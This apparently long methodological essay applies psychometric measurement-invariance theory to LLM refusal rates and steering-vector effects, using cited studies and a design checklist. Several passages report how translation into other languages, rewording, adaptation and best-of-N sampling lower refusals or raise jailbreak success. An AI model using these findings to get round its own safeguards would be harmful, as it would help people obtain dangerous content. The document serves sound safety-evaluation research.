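# Testing whether refusal scores and steering effects hold across phrasings, languages and framings

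## What it means for refusal scores and steering effects to be invariant

Psychologists check a test for measurement invariance before they compare scores between groups of people. A test is invariant if people with the same level of the trait it measures have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, trace the usual way of checking for it to the statistician Karl Jöreskog in 1971, and researchers have since applied it to surveys that span countries or years. The same idea applies to scores for AI language models, such as the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests and the effect of a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Papers usually measure either one with a single set of prompts and report the result as a fact about the model.

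Rewording the prompts can change a refusal score a lot or hardly at all. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five wordings each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of them in the original English, 71.6% in an English paraphrase and 58.6% in Chinese. The model may be less disposed to refuse in Chinese, or its disposition may be the same but measured differently by the Chinese prompts.

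Checks by Zhou and colleagues make it unlikely that chance, scoring errors or mistranslation alone explains the 47 missing refusals. They sent the original requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, at the setting that minimises random variation, and no request went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, Claude, decided which answers counted as refusals. A human annotator who labelled 185 answers without seeing Claude's labels agreed with it nearly as well in Chinese as in English, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93 against 0.95. Claude also judged that 93.8% of the Chinese translations kept the harmful intent, which leaves about 23 altered requests, enough to explain at most half of the missing refusals.

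The judge also recorded unsafe compliance, meaning answers with harmful content that someone could use. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often in Chinese than in English, but its unsafe compliance also fell, from 14.9% in English to 7.8% in Chinese. So at least a third of its Chinese answers neither refused nor gave usable harmful content; the corresponding minimum for English is 14%. Judging by refusal rates alone, one would conclude that the model is more dangerous in Chinese. It is an open question whether a refusal in Chinese indicates the same thing about the model as a refusal in English, and testing more prompts of the same kind would not settle it.

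### How researchers obtain the two numbers

To measure a refusal rate, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests, and a judge marks each answer as a refusal or not. The rate is the share of answers marked as refusals. The judge may be a list of phrases to match, a trained classifier or another language model. The eight safety benchmarks studied in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) include all three kinds. AdvBench, for instance, matches phrases, while HarmBench uses a language model. The measured rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the prompts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning could shift a reported rate of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points. For this reason, "item" will mean a prompt together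 with its scoring rule.

The tally is meant to measure what people care about, the model's tendency to refuse. Psychometricians call an unobserved attribute like this a construct. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) name this one "harmful refusal" and call it a hypothesis, because on the account of validity they adopt, a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The respondent, the counterpart of a person taking the test, is usually one model or one configuration of a model.

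Steering takes place inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, trace the idea of pushing on such internals to earlier image generators, in which moving an internal point along a fixed direction changed a facial expression without retraining. For language models a simple method goes by the name of difference in means. The researcher collects one set of prompts, A, that show the behaviour to suppress, and another, B, that show the behaviour to elicit. The researcher records the activations at one layer for every prompt, averages them within each set, and subtracts:

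v = mean activation over B − mean activation over A

Later, while the model works on a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation x at the same layer:

x ← x + αv

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the method in this form, where the multiplier α is the steering strength. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so setting α to zero restores the original behaviour. When the two sets are harmful and harmless prompts, the result is a refusal direction, and steering along it changes how often the model refuses. The steering effect is the difference in measured behaviour between the steered and unsteered runs, and steerability is the slope of that behaviour against α.

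Anyone who reports a steering effect has thus chosen wordings twice, once for the prompts that built the vector and once for the prompts that measured its effect, and both choices can affect the result. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions, although their average effects were similar. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) held the vector fixed, changed the test, and found that most of the apparent change in judgement was a preference for particular answer letters. The vector was built from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". With those letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the intended label relative to its rival by 4.63. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant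 "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the intended effect on the same questions was −0.33, while the letter that had originally stood for the intended label still gained 3.00 on its rival.

### A model of the score, and the definition

To say precisely what "measures the same thing" means, psychometricians write down how a construct produces a score. Let several models answer item j in wording condition g, and let the score be a quantity such as the share of ten sampled answers that refuse. The linear factor model is

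x(j,g) = ν(j,g) + λ(j,g) · θ + ε(j,g)

Here θ is the respondent's level of the construct, with zero as the average. The loading λ is how much the score rises when θ rises by one unit. The intercept ν is the expected score for a respondent with average θ. The error ε is everything else that affects the score, including random variation.

Suppose an item has an intercept of 0.6 and a loading of 0.2 in English. A model one unit above average in caution then refuses 80% of the time, and a model one unit below average refuses 40% of the time. If translation lowers only the intercept, to 0.5, the same two models refuse 70% and 30% of the time. Both look ten points less cautious, although their underlying caution hasn't changed.

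The general definition comes from the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh, in 1989. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, restate it as an equality of two probability distributions. With Y for the set of item scores, it reads

f(Y | θ, g) = f(Y | θ)

Once the construct θ is known, the group g adds nothing to a prediction of the scores. Wording may still affect the scores, but only by changing θ. William Meredith (1993) wrote the same condition using cumulative distributions, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Position*. They write that if the condition fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

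Psychologists mostly use g to stand for kinds of people. Adolf and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require this, and they extend it to one person who fills in the same questionnaire many times and whose mood may bias the answers. A wording condition is more like a mood than a nationality, because the same model is tested under every wording.

One model is not enough to test invariance, however, because a loading describes how scores vary as the construct varies, and a model in a single configuration supplies only one value of θ. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats invariance as inapplicable to the study of one model, but as something researchers may need to establish when they compare several models, versions or systematically varied sets of prompts. Researchers therefore cannot tell from Gemini 2.5 Pro's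 rates in English and Chinese alone whether the items had shifted.

### Three rungs

Researchers fit a series of factor models and hold more parameters equal across conditions at each step, which allows a stronger kind of comparison each time.

Configural invariance is the lowest level. It requires the same items to reflect the same factors in every condition, but their loadings can differ in size. Suppose a model's refusals of cybercrime requests and of weapons requests rise and fall together in plain English but vary separately inside a fictional frame. A single refusal score would then fit only the plain-English condition, and comparing scores across the two conditions would make no sense. Personality tests given to language models have failed to show this level of invariance. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*,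 gave a standard questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and could not recover the five clean factors that appear in human answers. Without those factors, there is no basis for a statement such as "this model is more extraverted than most people".

Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings be equal across conditions. A one-unit change in the construct then means the same in each condition, so researchers may compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains. For example, they could test whether refusal rises with model size as steeply in Swahili as in English, but not yet whether models refuse more in one language than the other, because the intercepts may differ.

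For steering, equal loadings go further than one might expect. A steering effect is the difference between two scores in one wording condition, so the intercept drops out:

x(steered) − x(unsteered) = λ · (θ steered − θ unsteered) + error

If the loadings match, a researcher can compare a vector's effect on paraphrased prompts with its effect on the originals, even if the paraphrases start from a lower baseline. This holds only if steering acts through the construct and leaves ν and λ unchanged. The reassigned letters in Gao and colleagues' experiment illustrate how this condition can fail. A vector that favours the letter C, whatever C means, changes the item's intercept but not the judgement. A study of steering across wordings therefore has to consider differences between steered and unsteered runs as well as differences between wordings.

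Scalar invariance adds the requirement of equal intercepts. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* describes it as the minimum for comparing means on the construct. The claim "Gemini 2.5 Pro is less inclined to refuse in Chinese" requires scalar invariance, and so does any table that presents refusal rates in different languages as comparable levels of safety.

Even scalar invariance does not fully meet Mellenbergh's definition, which concerns the whole distribution of scores. Strict invariance also requires the errors to have equal variance. Van De Schoot and colleagues say that strict invariance rarely holds in surveys of people, and that researchers often ignore the problem and compare the averages anyway.

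### Yes-or-no answers

A straight line suits a score that can take many values. Most refusal data consist of single verdicts, refused or not, and a line would soon predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that deals with individual test questions, uses an S-shaped curve. In the two-parameter version,

P(refusal) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

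The difficulty b is the level of θ at which a model refuses half the time, so models seldom refuse a difficult item. The discrimination a determines how steeply the probability of refusal rises around that point. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this curve to the answers of up to 192 models and found that discrimination varied about tenfold between items within each benchmark, whereas a raw refusal rate weights these items equally.

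Multiplying out the bracket gives aθ − ab, so a corresponds to the loading in the factor model and −ab to the intercept. Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same dimensions in each wording. Metric invariance also requires each item's a to be equal across wordings, and scalar invariance further requires each item's b to be equal. The two traditions differ more in practice than in substance. Factor analysts tend to test a whole set of items at once, as *Scale length does matter* notes, while users of item response theory test each item separately.

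An item that breaks the rule shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means it gives different results in two conditions for respondents who are equal on the construct. DIF is uniform when the difference has the same direction at every level of the construct, which happens when only b has changed. It is non-uniform when the difference shrinks, grows or reverses as θ rises, which happens when a has changed. The table gives a worked example with one invented item and three models.

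| Model's level θ | Original wording (a = 1.5, b = 0) | Harder wording (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) | Flatter wording (a = 0.5, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 10% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 68% | 62% |
| Average | 50% | 37% | 50% |

The harder wording makes every model look less cautious. The flatter wording makes the least cautious model look more cautious and the most cautious model look less cautious, leaving the average over the three unchanged. Anyone who compared only average refusal rates would conclude that the flatter wording is equivalent.

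Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of curve to refusals in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using 61 model configurations and ten languages. Their version of the curve adds language terms to the difficulty and to the model's ability, but gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language. It can therefore represent uniform DIF, but not a prompt that separates cautious from incautious models well in English and poorly in Thai.

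The curve also complicates the earlier point about steering, because the same change in θ can change the refusal rate by different amounts. Suppose a vector raises θ from 0 to 1 in two wordings of an item with a = 1.5. In the wording with b = 0, the refusal rate rises from 50% to 82%, an effect of 32 percentage points. In the wording with b = −2, the model already refused almost always, and the rate rises from 95% to 99%, an effect of 4 points. In log-odds, the quantity inside σ, the effect is 1.5 in both. An analyst who compares steering effects as differences in refusal rate can therefore find a difference between wordings that comes entirely from their baselines.

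### Reliability, robustness and real differences

Three related ideas are easy to confuse with invariance. One is reliability, which means that the same test, given again, gives the same score. Zhou and colleagues tested this by sending the same English requests to DeepSeek-V3 again. The wording differed in 98% of the repeated responses, but the safety label never changed. A reliable test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy. Lin also counts agreement between equivalent prompts as a form of reliability, as with parallel forms of an exam. That is reasonable for wordings meant to be interchangeable, but agreement in totals is weaker than invariance. The flatter wording, for example, kept the average at 50% without being invariant.

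Robustness, in the ordinary sense, means that a model behaves the same way when the wording changes. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tests for failures of robustness by rewording 2,000 harmless prompts five times each and checking whether models accept one phrasing and reject a near-copy. Some models refused more without being less consistent. Robustness is a property of a model, whereas invariance is a property of a set of items, and either can occur without the other. A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust, but its answers carry no information about whether the items work alike. Conversely, a fictional frame might really lower a model's inclination to refuse, in which case its behaviour would change with the wording even though each item's curve stayed the same. Matching totals do not establish robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's totals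 were 264 and 265 refusals, yet across all five wordings it gave mixed verdicts on 38.6% of the requests.

Invariance allows for real differences in how cautious a model is. As Stewart and colleagues put it, "Overall differences in safety do not constitute differential functioning." If a model is truly less cautious in Chinese, its refusals should fall on every item by the amount that the item's curve predicts. Rewording may also change the request itself. Zhou and colleagues recast prompts as indirect or hypothetical questions, and their judge rated the harmful intent as intact in only 82.4% of them, so a lower refusal rate on these prompts may partly be the proper response to milder requests.

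Zhang and colleagues found that harmful requests to xAI's Grok models succeeded 22.0% of the time in English but only 12.3% in Bengali. The Bengali answers might have looked safe because the models failed to understand the requests and so could not comply. But when the researchers had another model check the Grok answers for incomprehension, the rate was 2.2% overall, far too low to explain the gap, so the difference looks real.

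Item scores alone cannot fully prove invariance. Suppose a change of language raises the difficulty b of every item by the same amount c. Because the curve depends only on θ − b, each probability is the same as if the items had not changed and every model's θ had dropped by c. No amount of data can distinguish these two explanations. Statistics can detect items that depart from the common shift, but determining the shift itself requires a further assumption, usually that certain items, the anchors, behave alike in every condition.

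## Designing the test

Researchers cannot tell from item scores whether every item has shifted or every model has, so what an invariance test can show depends heavily on the choices they make before testing begins. They decide what to measure, which models to test, which items and wordings to use, and how to score the answers, and each decision limits the next.

### What the score should estimate

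A refusal rate estimates an underlying quantity, and two rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this argument about attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker obtains a harmful answer. They give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the underlying quantities would support the claim being made. Measurement validity means that the observed rates measure those quantities accurately. To define the quantity, a researcher has to state what counts as success, what population of requests the prompts represent, and what conditions the attacker works under.

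Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The higher rate came from drawing 392 responses per request and keeping the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the lower rate came from a single response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%, so the two rates are weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study, with a different judge, had reported for the best of 17 attack methods.

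A comparison between wordings can depend on how many responses are sampled per request and how they are scored. Suppose a model always complies with two of ten requests in English and never with the other eight, but in translation complies with each of the ten 20% of the time. With one response per request, the expected compliance rate is 20% in both languages. With ten responses per request, counting a request if any response complies, the expected rate is still 20% in English but 89% in translation. Either measure may be worth knowing, but the test has to use the same one in every condition.

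A construct's name should be as narrow as its measurement. Lin advises researchers to start with a label tied to the behaviour, such as "self-referential response consistency" instead of "LLM selfhood". "Explicit refusal of harmful requests" is a better name than "safety" for the same reason. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, put 100 harmful requests to four small models in English and Somali and called the difference in refusals an "explicit-refusal transfer gap". The narrow name was justified, because 273 of the 303 Somali answers that did not refuse were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

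### Who answers

The respondents can be separate models, several configurations of one model, or steered copies of a model. Separate models differ in caution because their developers trained them differently, and a refusal test should detect that kind of variation. But there are few separate models. Stewart and colleagues had 81 for 398 items, while tests for people often have thousands of respondents.

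In a small pool of models, an item can split the models perfectly, so that every model above some level of caution refuses and every model below it complies. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. To measure this problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. When the researchers added prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. An invariance test compares these estimates across wordings, so without priors, noise could easily look like a difference in loadings.

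The models are also related. Of the 81 in the study by Stewart and colleagues, 21 came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one developer share much of their training. Sometimes the relation is closer still. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested Llama models of three sizes, but Meta had made the two smaller ones by cutting down the largest and training them to imitate bigger models. For estimating an average, n models in families of m, with a correlation ρ between members, carry about as much information as

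n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Eighty models in ten families of eight, with ρ = 0.5, count as about 18. Lin recommends multilevel models or a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, which here means whole families (a bootstrap recomputes a result on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies). With few clusters, the usual corrections become unreliable too and need adjusting.

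Configurations of one model are easier to get. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message, can make a model more or less cautious, and a researcher can write dozens. But the instruction may affect answers to some items and not others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Under the two selective instructions, answers tended not to fit the pattern expected at any single level of θ. A statistic that measures this misfit detected at least 80% of these cases while flagging 10% of ordinary models. A configuration that fails this check isn't simply a more cautious respondent. Repeated runs of one configuration reduce the error in its score but don't add respondents.

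A configuration also includes the model's numerical precision. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model at lower precision, about one in ten verdicts changed.

Using steered copies as respondents is circular, because the test needs respondents that differ in θ while the items stay the same, and whether steering does this is part of what is being tested. As the experiment with reassigned answer letters showed, a vector can move the intercepts instead. Steering may also fail to move θ. Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction linked to giving up a correct answer under pressure and removed it from the activations of three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers that turned into wrong ones fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). They found no detectable effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the altered copies might add little to the originals as respondents. Llama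 also fell into repetition loops in 13% of its answers in the software they needed for such interventions, with or without the intervention, compared with under 1% in their ordinary software. An unsteered baseline therefore has to run in the same software as the steered copies.

The safest design estimates loadings and intercepts from separate models and treats configurations and steered copies as further observations nested within their base model. A high internal-consistency statistic is not evidence that the pool is suitable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that a statistical baseline without a language model beat every language model on the measures that depend on the sample. Cronbach's alpha, the most common internal-consistency statistic, reflects the questionnaire more than the respondents.

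### The same model under every wording

Standard invariance tests assume that each group contains different people. Here the same model usually answers every version of an item, and peculiarities in its answer to one version tend to recur in the others. A factor model should therefore treat the wordings as repeated measurements and let an item's errors correlate across them.

For a single model and two wordings, the simplest way to account for the pairing is McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose verdict changed. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests in the original wording and 50 in a paraphrase. A test for independent groups gives a p-value of about 0.15. If 12 requests were refused only in the original and 2 only in the paraphrase, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.013. With 30 and 20 instead, the difference in rates is still ten points, but the p-value is 0.20. Dahir used this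 test to compare English and Somali. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 73 requests only in English and 2 only in Somali, which is strong evidence that its behaviour differs between the two languages.

That result comes from one model, however. With four models, a refusal gap can be measured in each, but four are far too few to estimate how strongly each item depends on a common construct. When several answers come from one question, the question is the unit to resample. Aamir and Bin Adil resampled questions to compute their intervals, because otherwise five linked answers would have counted as five independent pieces of evidence.

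### Items

An item belongs in a refusal test only if complying with it would be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" prompts in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answers such prompts is not necessarily incautious, and small changes in wording can probably make a borderline request acceptable or unacceptable.

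Each part of the construct needs several items, because a single prompt cannot show whether a refusal reflects the model's caution or the peculiarities of that prompt. Items that every model refuses, or that none does, contribute nothing to estimates of discrimination, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped them. Lin warns against reusing published items word for word, because they may have been in a model's training data. This matters especially when the original is one of the wordings under test. A model might refuse a famous benchmark prompt because it was trained on that prompt, yet comply with a paraphrase it was not trained on, and the difference would be weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing in general.

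Filtering items based on one wording can also bias the comparison. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers English and seven African languages. For part of it, people in Nigeria wrote requests in English, and the researchers discarded those that GPT-5.2 easily refused and had the remaining 343 translated. Some requests will have survived the filter because of a quirk in their English wording that translation removes. For GPT-5.2 and similar models, this would make refusal in English look too low compared with the other languages. Filtering on all wordings together, or not at all, avoids the problem.

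### Wordings that ask for the same thing

The test design should specify what stays fixed in each wording condition. Akinode and colleagues translated 100 English requests into seven languages, both as written and after adapting them to African settings with local names and institutions. They also tested the adapted versions in English, so the effects of translation and adaptation can be separated. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of the original English requests. The figure was 15% with translation alone (averaged over the seven languages), 23% with adaptation alone and 28% with both. Anyone who compared only the original English requests with the adapted translations would have attributed the whole 25-point rise to language, although adaptation alone produced a 20-point rise in English.

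The language of the system prompt may also affect the results. Dahir gave every model an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", even when the request was in Somali. An English instruction may work better with an English request, so part of the gap between the two languages could come from the mismatch. Running the test with a Somali version of the instruction as well would help show how much.

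Researchers often check automatically whether paraphrases keep the original meaning. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, a study of stereotypes in four languages, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) had two language models each write ten paraphrases of every stereotype. After a grammar check, they kept a paraphrase only if a sentence-encoding model rated its similarity to the original at 0.7 or higher (the maximum is 1) and a second model put the probability of a contradiction, in either direction, at 0.8 or lower. About ten paraphrases per stereotype remained. Native speakers then judged a sample of 90 pairs per language, mixed with ten deliberate mismatches to check their attention, and accepted between 91% and 97.5% of the paraphrases.

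Paraphrases that pass these filters can still produce different scores, as described below. Among those that passed, Stepanova and colleagues found almost no correlation between distance from the original wording and change in the score. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that textual similarity cannot predict which paraphrases will shift a score.

Aamir and Bin Adil found that paraphrases meant to be interchangeable had very different effects. They asked eight models 568 trivia questions, objected to each answer and scored the model's second answer. They counted a correct first answer as abandoned if the model then committed to no answer. The objection could express simple doubt, cite an expert, show distress or appeal to what other people think, and each kind had five wordings. The first wording of each kind led to abandonment in 0.9% of cases, while three of the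 other four did so in 25% to 30%.

Those three wordings dropped the explicit request to reconsider. For simple doubt, the first wording was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and one of the three was "That doesn't sound right to me." Without a question to answer, models often replied to the remark itself. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed would explain that it had no friends. When the researchers regraded the replies counted as abandoned answers, between 50% (for Llama-3.2-3B) and 99% (for Qwen2.5-0.5B) rejected the premise of the objection in this way instead of withdrawing the answer. Much of the apparent rise in abandonment therefore reflected a change in what the user was asking for.

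A similarity filter might well have passed these paraphrases, since the shorter remark is close in meaning to the longer one and doesn't contradict it. A better check is to list the claims, requests and assumptions in each wording and compare the lists. Two people who don't know the results should do this separately. Researchers should then run a small pilot on items that the main test won't use, and count every outcome for each wording. Aamir and Bin Adil had registered their wordings in advance and rightly declined to change them after seeing the data, so a pilot would have been their only chance to fix them. In the pilot, researchers should look for signs that the model understood a different request. If they discard every paraphrase that changes the refusal rate, they select the result they set out to test.

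Another limit of their design was that each question appeared with only one of the five wordings of each kind. This is enough to average over wordings, which proved valuable. In earlier work with a single sentence of each kind, among questions where only one of the two overturned Llama-3.2-1B's answer, distress did so four times as often as simple doubt. With five wordings the counts were 30 and 35, and the effect was gone. But testing whether a particular item behaves differently in a particular wording requires every model to answer every item in every wording.

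### Scoring the answers

Many tests record only whether a model refused, which groups harmful answers with answers that make no sense. Akinode and colleagues instead label an answer "refused" if the model explicitly declines, "jailbroken" if it substantially fulfils the harmful request, and "deflected" if it does neither, often because the model seems not to have understood. The table gives their averages over 16 models.

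| Outcome | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Jailbroken | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusal falls by 15.4 points in the African languages, but harmful answers rise by only 1.4. The models therefore look much less safe in those languages if the test only records whether they refused, but about equally safe if it only records whether the answer was harmful. Neither score measures deflection, which is where the main change occurs.

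Dropping deflected answers before computing the refusal rate can leave an unrepresentative set of requests. In the Somali study, it raises Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate from 25% to 86%, but the new rate is based on 29 of the 100 requests. These were presumably ones that were easier for the model to process, and they may not resemble the other 71. Harmless prompts help to interpret such cases. When Dahir gave the same model 50 harmless requests in Somali, none of its answers was on topic, so its unclear answers to harmful requests are weak evidence about its tendency to refuse.

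Researchers should decide how to code responses before they see results, because that choice can reverse an effect. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aamir and Bin Adil found that distress produced wrong answers less often than simple doubt did, with an odds ratio of 0.41 (1 would mean no difference). When they also counted abandoned answers, the effect reversed, with a ratio of 1.47, though this second result could be due to chance.

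Coding may also explain an inconsistency in their results for Qwen2.5-14B. The overall rates for the two kinds of objection were 19.5% and 18.8%, a difference of 0.7 points. In the question-by-question comparison, only simple doubt produced a wrong answer on 33 of the 339 questions and only distress did on 10, which implies a difference of 6.8 points in the overall rates. They conclude that overall rates can mislead where a paired test does not, but pairing changes the uncertainty of the difference, not its size, so the two calculations must have counted different outcomes or different answers.

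Errors by the judge can create differences between wordings too. If α is the true share of harmful answers, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected observed share is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the proportion of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and FPR is the proportion of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected observed rates are 0.60 and 0.46. A TPR of 0.90 with an FPR of 0.30 produces the first, and 0.76 with 0.16 produces the second. Equal accuracy is no protection. If the researcher knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the truth:

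α = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the second.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing one model in two languages, where the judge's accuracy often differs too. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers. GPT-4.1, their main judge, agreed with the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. With Gemini 3.5 as the judge, the figures were 75% and 63%, so the size of the gap between languages depends on the judge. Agreement rates don't show which kind of error the judge makes more often, so a test needs the judge's error rate for each outcome in each wording. Estimating a false positive rate near 0.3 to within ten percentage points takes about 80 hand-labelled harmless answers per wording.

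A perfect score on a spot-check can mislead if the sampled answers are easy to label. The judge in the Somali study matched Dahir's labels on all 74 answers checked, but only six of those answers complied, and Dahir notes that most of the others were formulaic refusals or obvious nonsense. The judge also declined to label 34 of the 800 answers, 22 of them in Somali. Dahir labeled those by hand, since dropping them would have removed more Somali answers than English ones.

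Some judges grade answers on a scale, and converting those grades to pass or fail can exaggerate a small change and hide a more dangerous one. Stewart and colleagues analysed scores from two judges using a five-point scale, and counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. Suppose a model's ten answers are scored from 0 to 1, with six scoring 1 and four scoring 0.5. The pass rate is 60% and the mean is 0.80. If a paraphrase makes three of the full refusals slightly hedged, at 0.75, the pass rate halves to 30% but the mean falls only to 0.725. If a different paraphrase makes the four middling answers fully harmful, scoring 0, the pass rate stays at 60% but the mean falls to 0.60.

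Stewart and colleagues made their choice because a statistical model for graded answers has to estimate several thresholds per item, and 81 related models provide little data for each threshold. A reasonable compromise is to keep the grades, run the main analysis on a cut-off fixed in advance, and repeat it at one or two other cut-offs.

### How many paraphrases

No study described here has measured how many paraphrases a refusal test needs, but the stereotype data give a rough guide. Stepanova and colleagues randomly split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two halves, scored every stereotype with each half, and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 200 times for each of nine models. The average correlation, called split-half reliability, was between 0.62 and 0.68 depending on the score used, and was higher in English than in Chinese.

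With about ten paraphrases per stereotype, each half contained about five. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, predicts how reliability grows with the number of interchangeable measurements. If r is the reliability of a single paraphrase, the reliability of the average of k paraphrases is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.6 to 0.7 with five paraphrases implies 0.23 to 0.32 with one. Reaching 0.8 takes 9 to 14 paraphrases, and reaching 0.9 takes 20 to 30. These estimates are for ranking individual items by a score based on word probabilities, so refusal could well behave differently. A pilot can estimate the single-paraphrase reliability for the items being tested.

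Fewer paraphrases may be enough if the claim concerns only a model's average over many items, because the effects of particular wordings partly cancel across items. A flaw shared by every paraphrase of a certain type doesn't cancel. For example, fifty objections that all omit the request to reconsider would give very reliable results, but they wouldn't measure how the model responds to that request.

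### A short design checklist

1. Write down the quantity to estimate, including the number of responses per prompt and how to combine them, and name it after the behaviour.
2. List the respondents by family. Decide how the analysis will handle related models and repeated answers from the same model.
3. Choose items that a model clearly ought to refuse, with several for each kind of harm, and do not select them by their results in one wording.
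4. For every wording, record what it asserts, asks and presupposes. Have people check this, then run a pilot on separate items.
5. Give every item in every wording to every model, with the same software, numerical precision and settings.
6. Score refusal, compliance and deflection separately, and include harmless prompts in each language.
7. Hand-label enough answers in each wording to estimate the judge's error rates for each outcome.
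8. Fix the coding, the cut-offs and the number of paraphrases before collecting the main data.

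## Checking whether refusal prompts measure one thing

Adding up refusals gives a single score even if the prompts measure different things. The configural step tests whether they measure the same thing. If one tendency produces all the answers, models that refuse one prompt more often than their peers should also refuse the others more often. If refusal rates vary together only within separate groups of prompts, a single score mixes several tendencies. Configural invariance requires the same grouping in every wording, so it makes sense to identify the grouping in the original wording first.

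The most complete example for refusal is an audit of HarmBench by Stewart and colleagues. They used verdicts from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that combines several datasets into one safety score. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure the refusal of harmful requests, but three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. They could test only the fourth, HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%. Their analysis covered 81 models and 398 items.

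### Comparing eigenvalues with random data

The researcher first correlates every pair of items across the language models and computes the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, which requires no model of how refusals arise. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one weighted sum of the items captures, starting with the sum that captures the most. A single strong tendency produces one large eigenvalue and many small ones.

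Chance alone makes some eigenvalues large, especially when there are fewer models than items. Parallel analysis accounts for this by generating many random tables of the same size, in which each item keeps its pass rate but the items are unrelated. The researcher then counts only the real eigenvalues that exceed the random ones. In HarmBench, several eigenvalues after the first exceeded this cutoff. Stewart and colleagues treat this as evidence against a single factor, but they don't take the number of eigenvalues above the cutoff as the number of factors.

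Yes-or-no items can produce extra eigenvalues even when they all measure one tendency. Suppose models pass one item 50% of the time and another 90% of the time, and every model that passes the harder item also passes the easier one. The two items still correlate at only 0.33, the highest value these pass rates allow. Items therefore correlate best with items of similar difficulty, and the easy ones can look like a separate group. A better cutoff for the eigenvalues would come from tables simulated from a fitted one-factor model, since the simulated tables contain the same effect.

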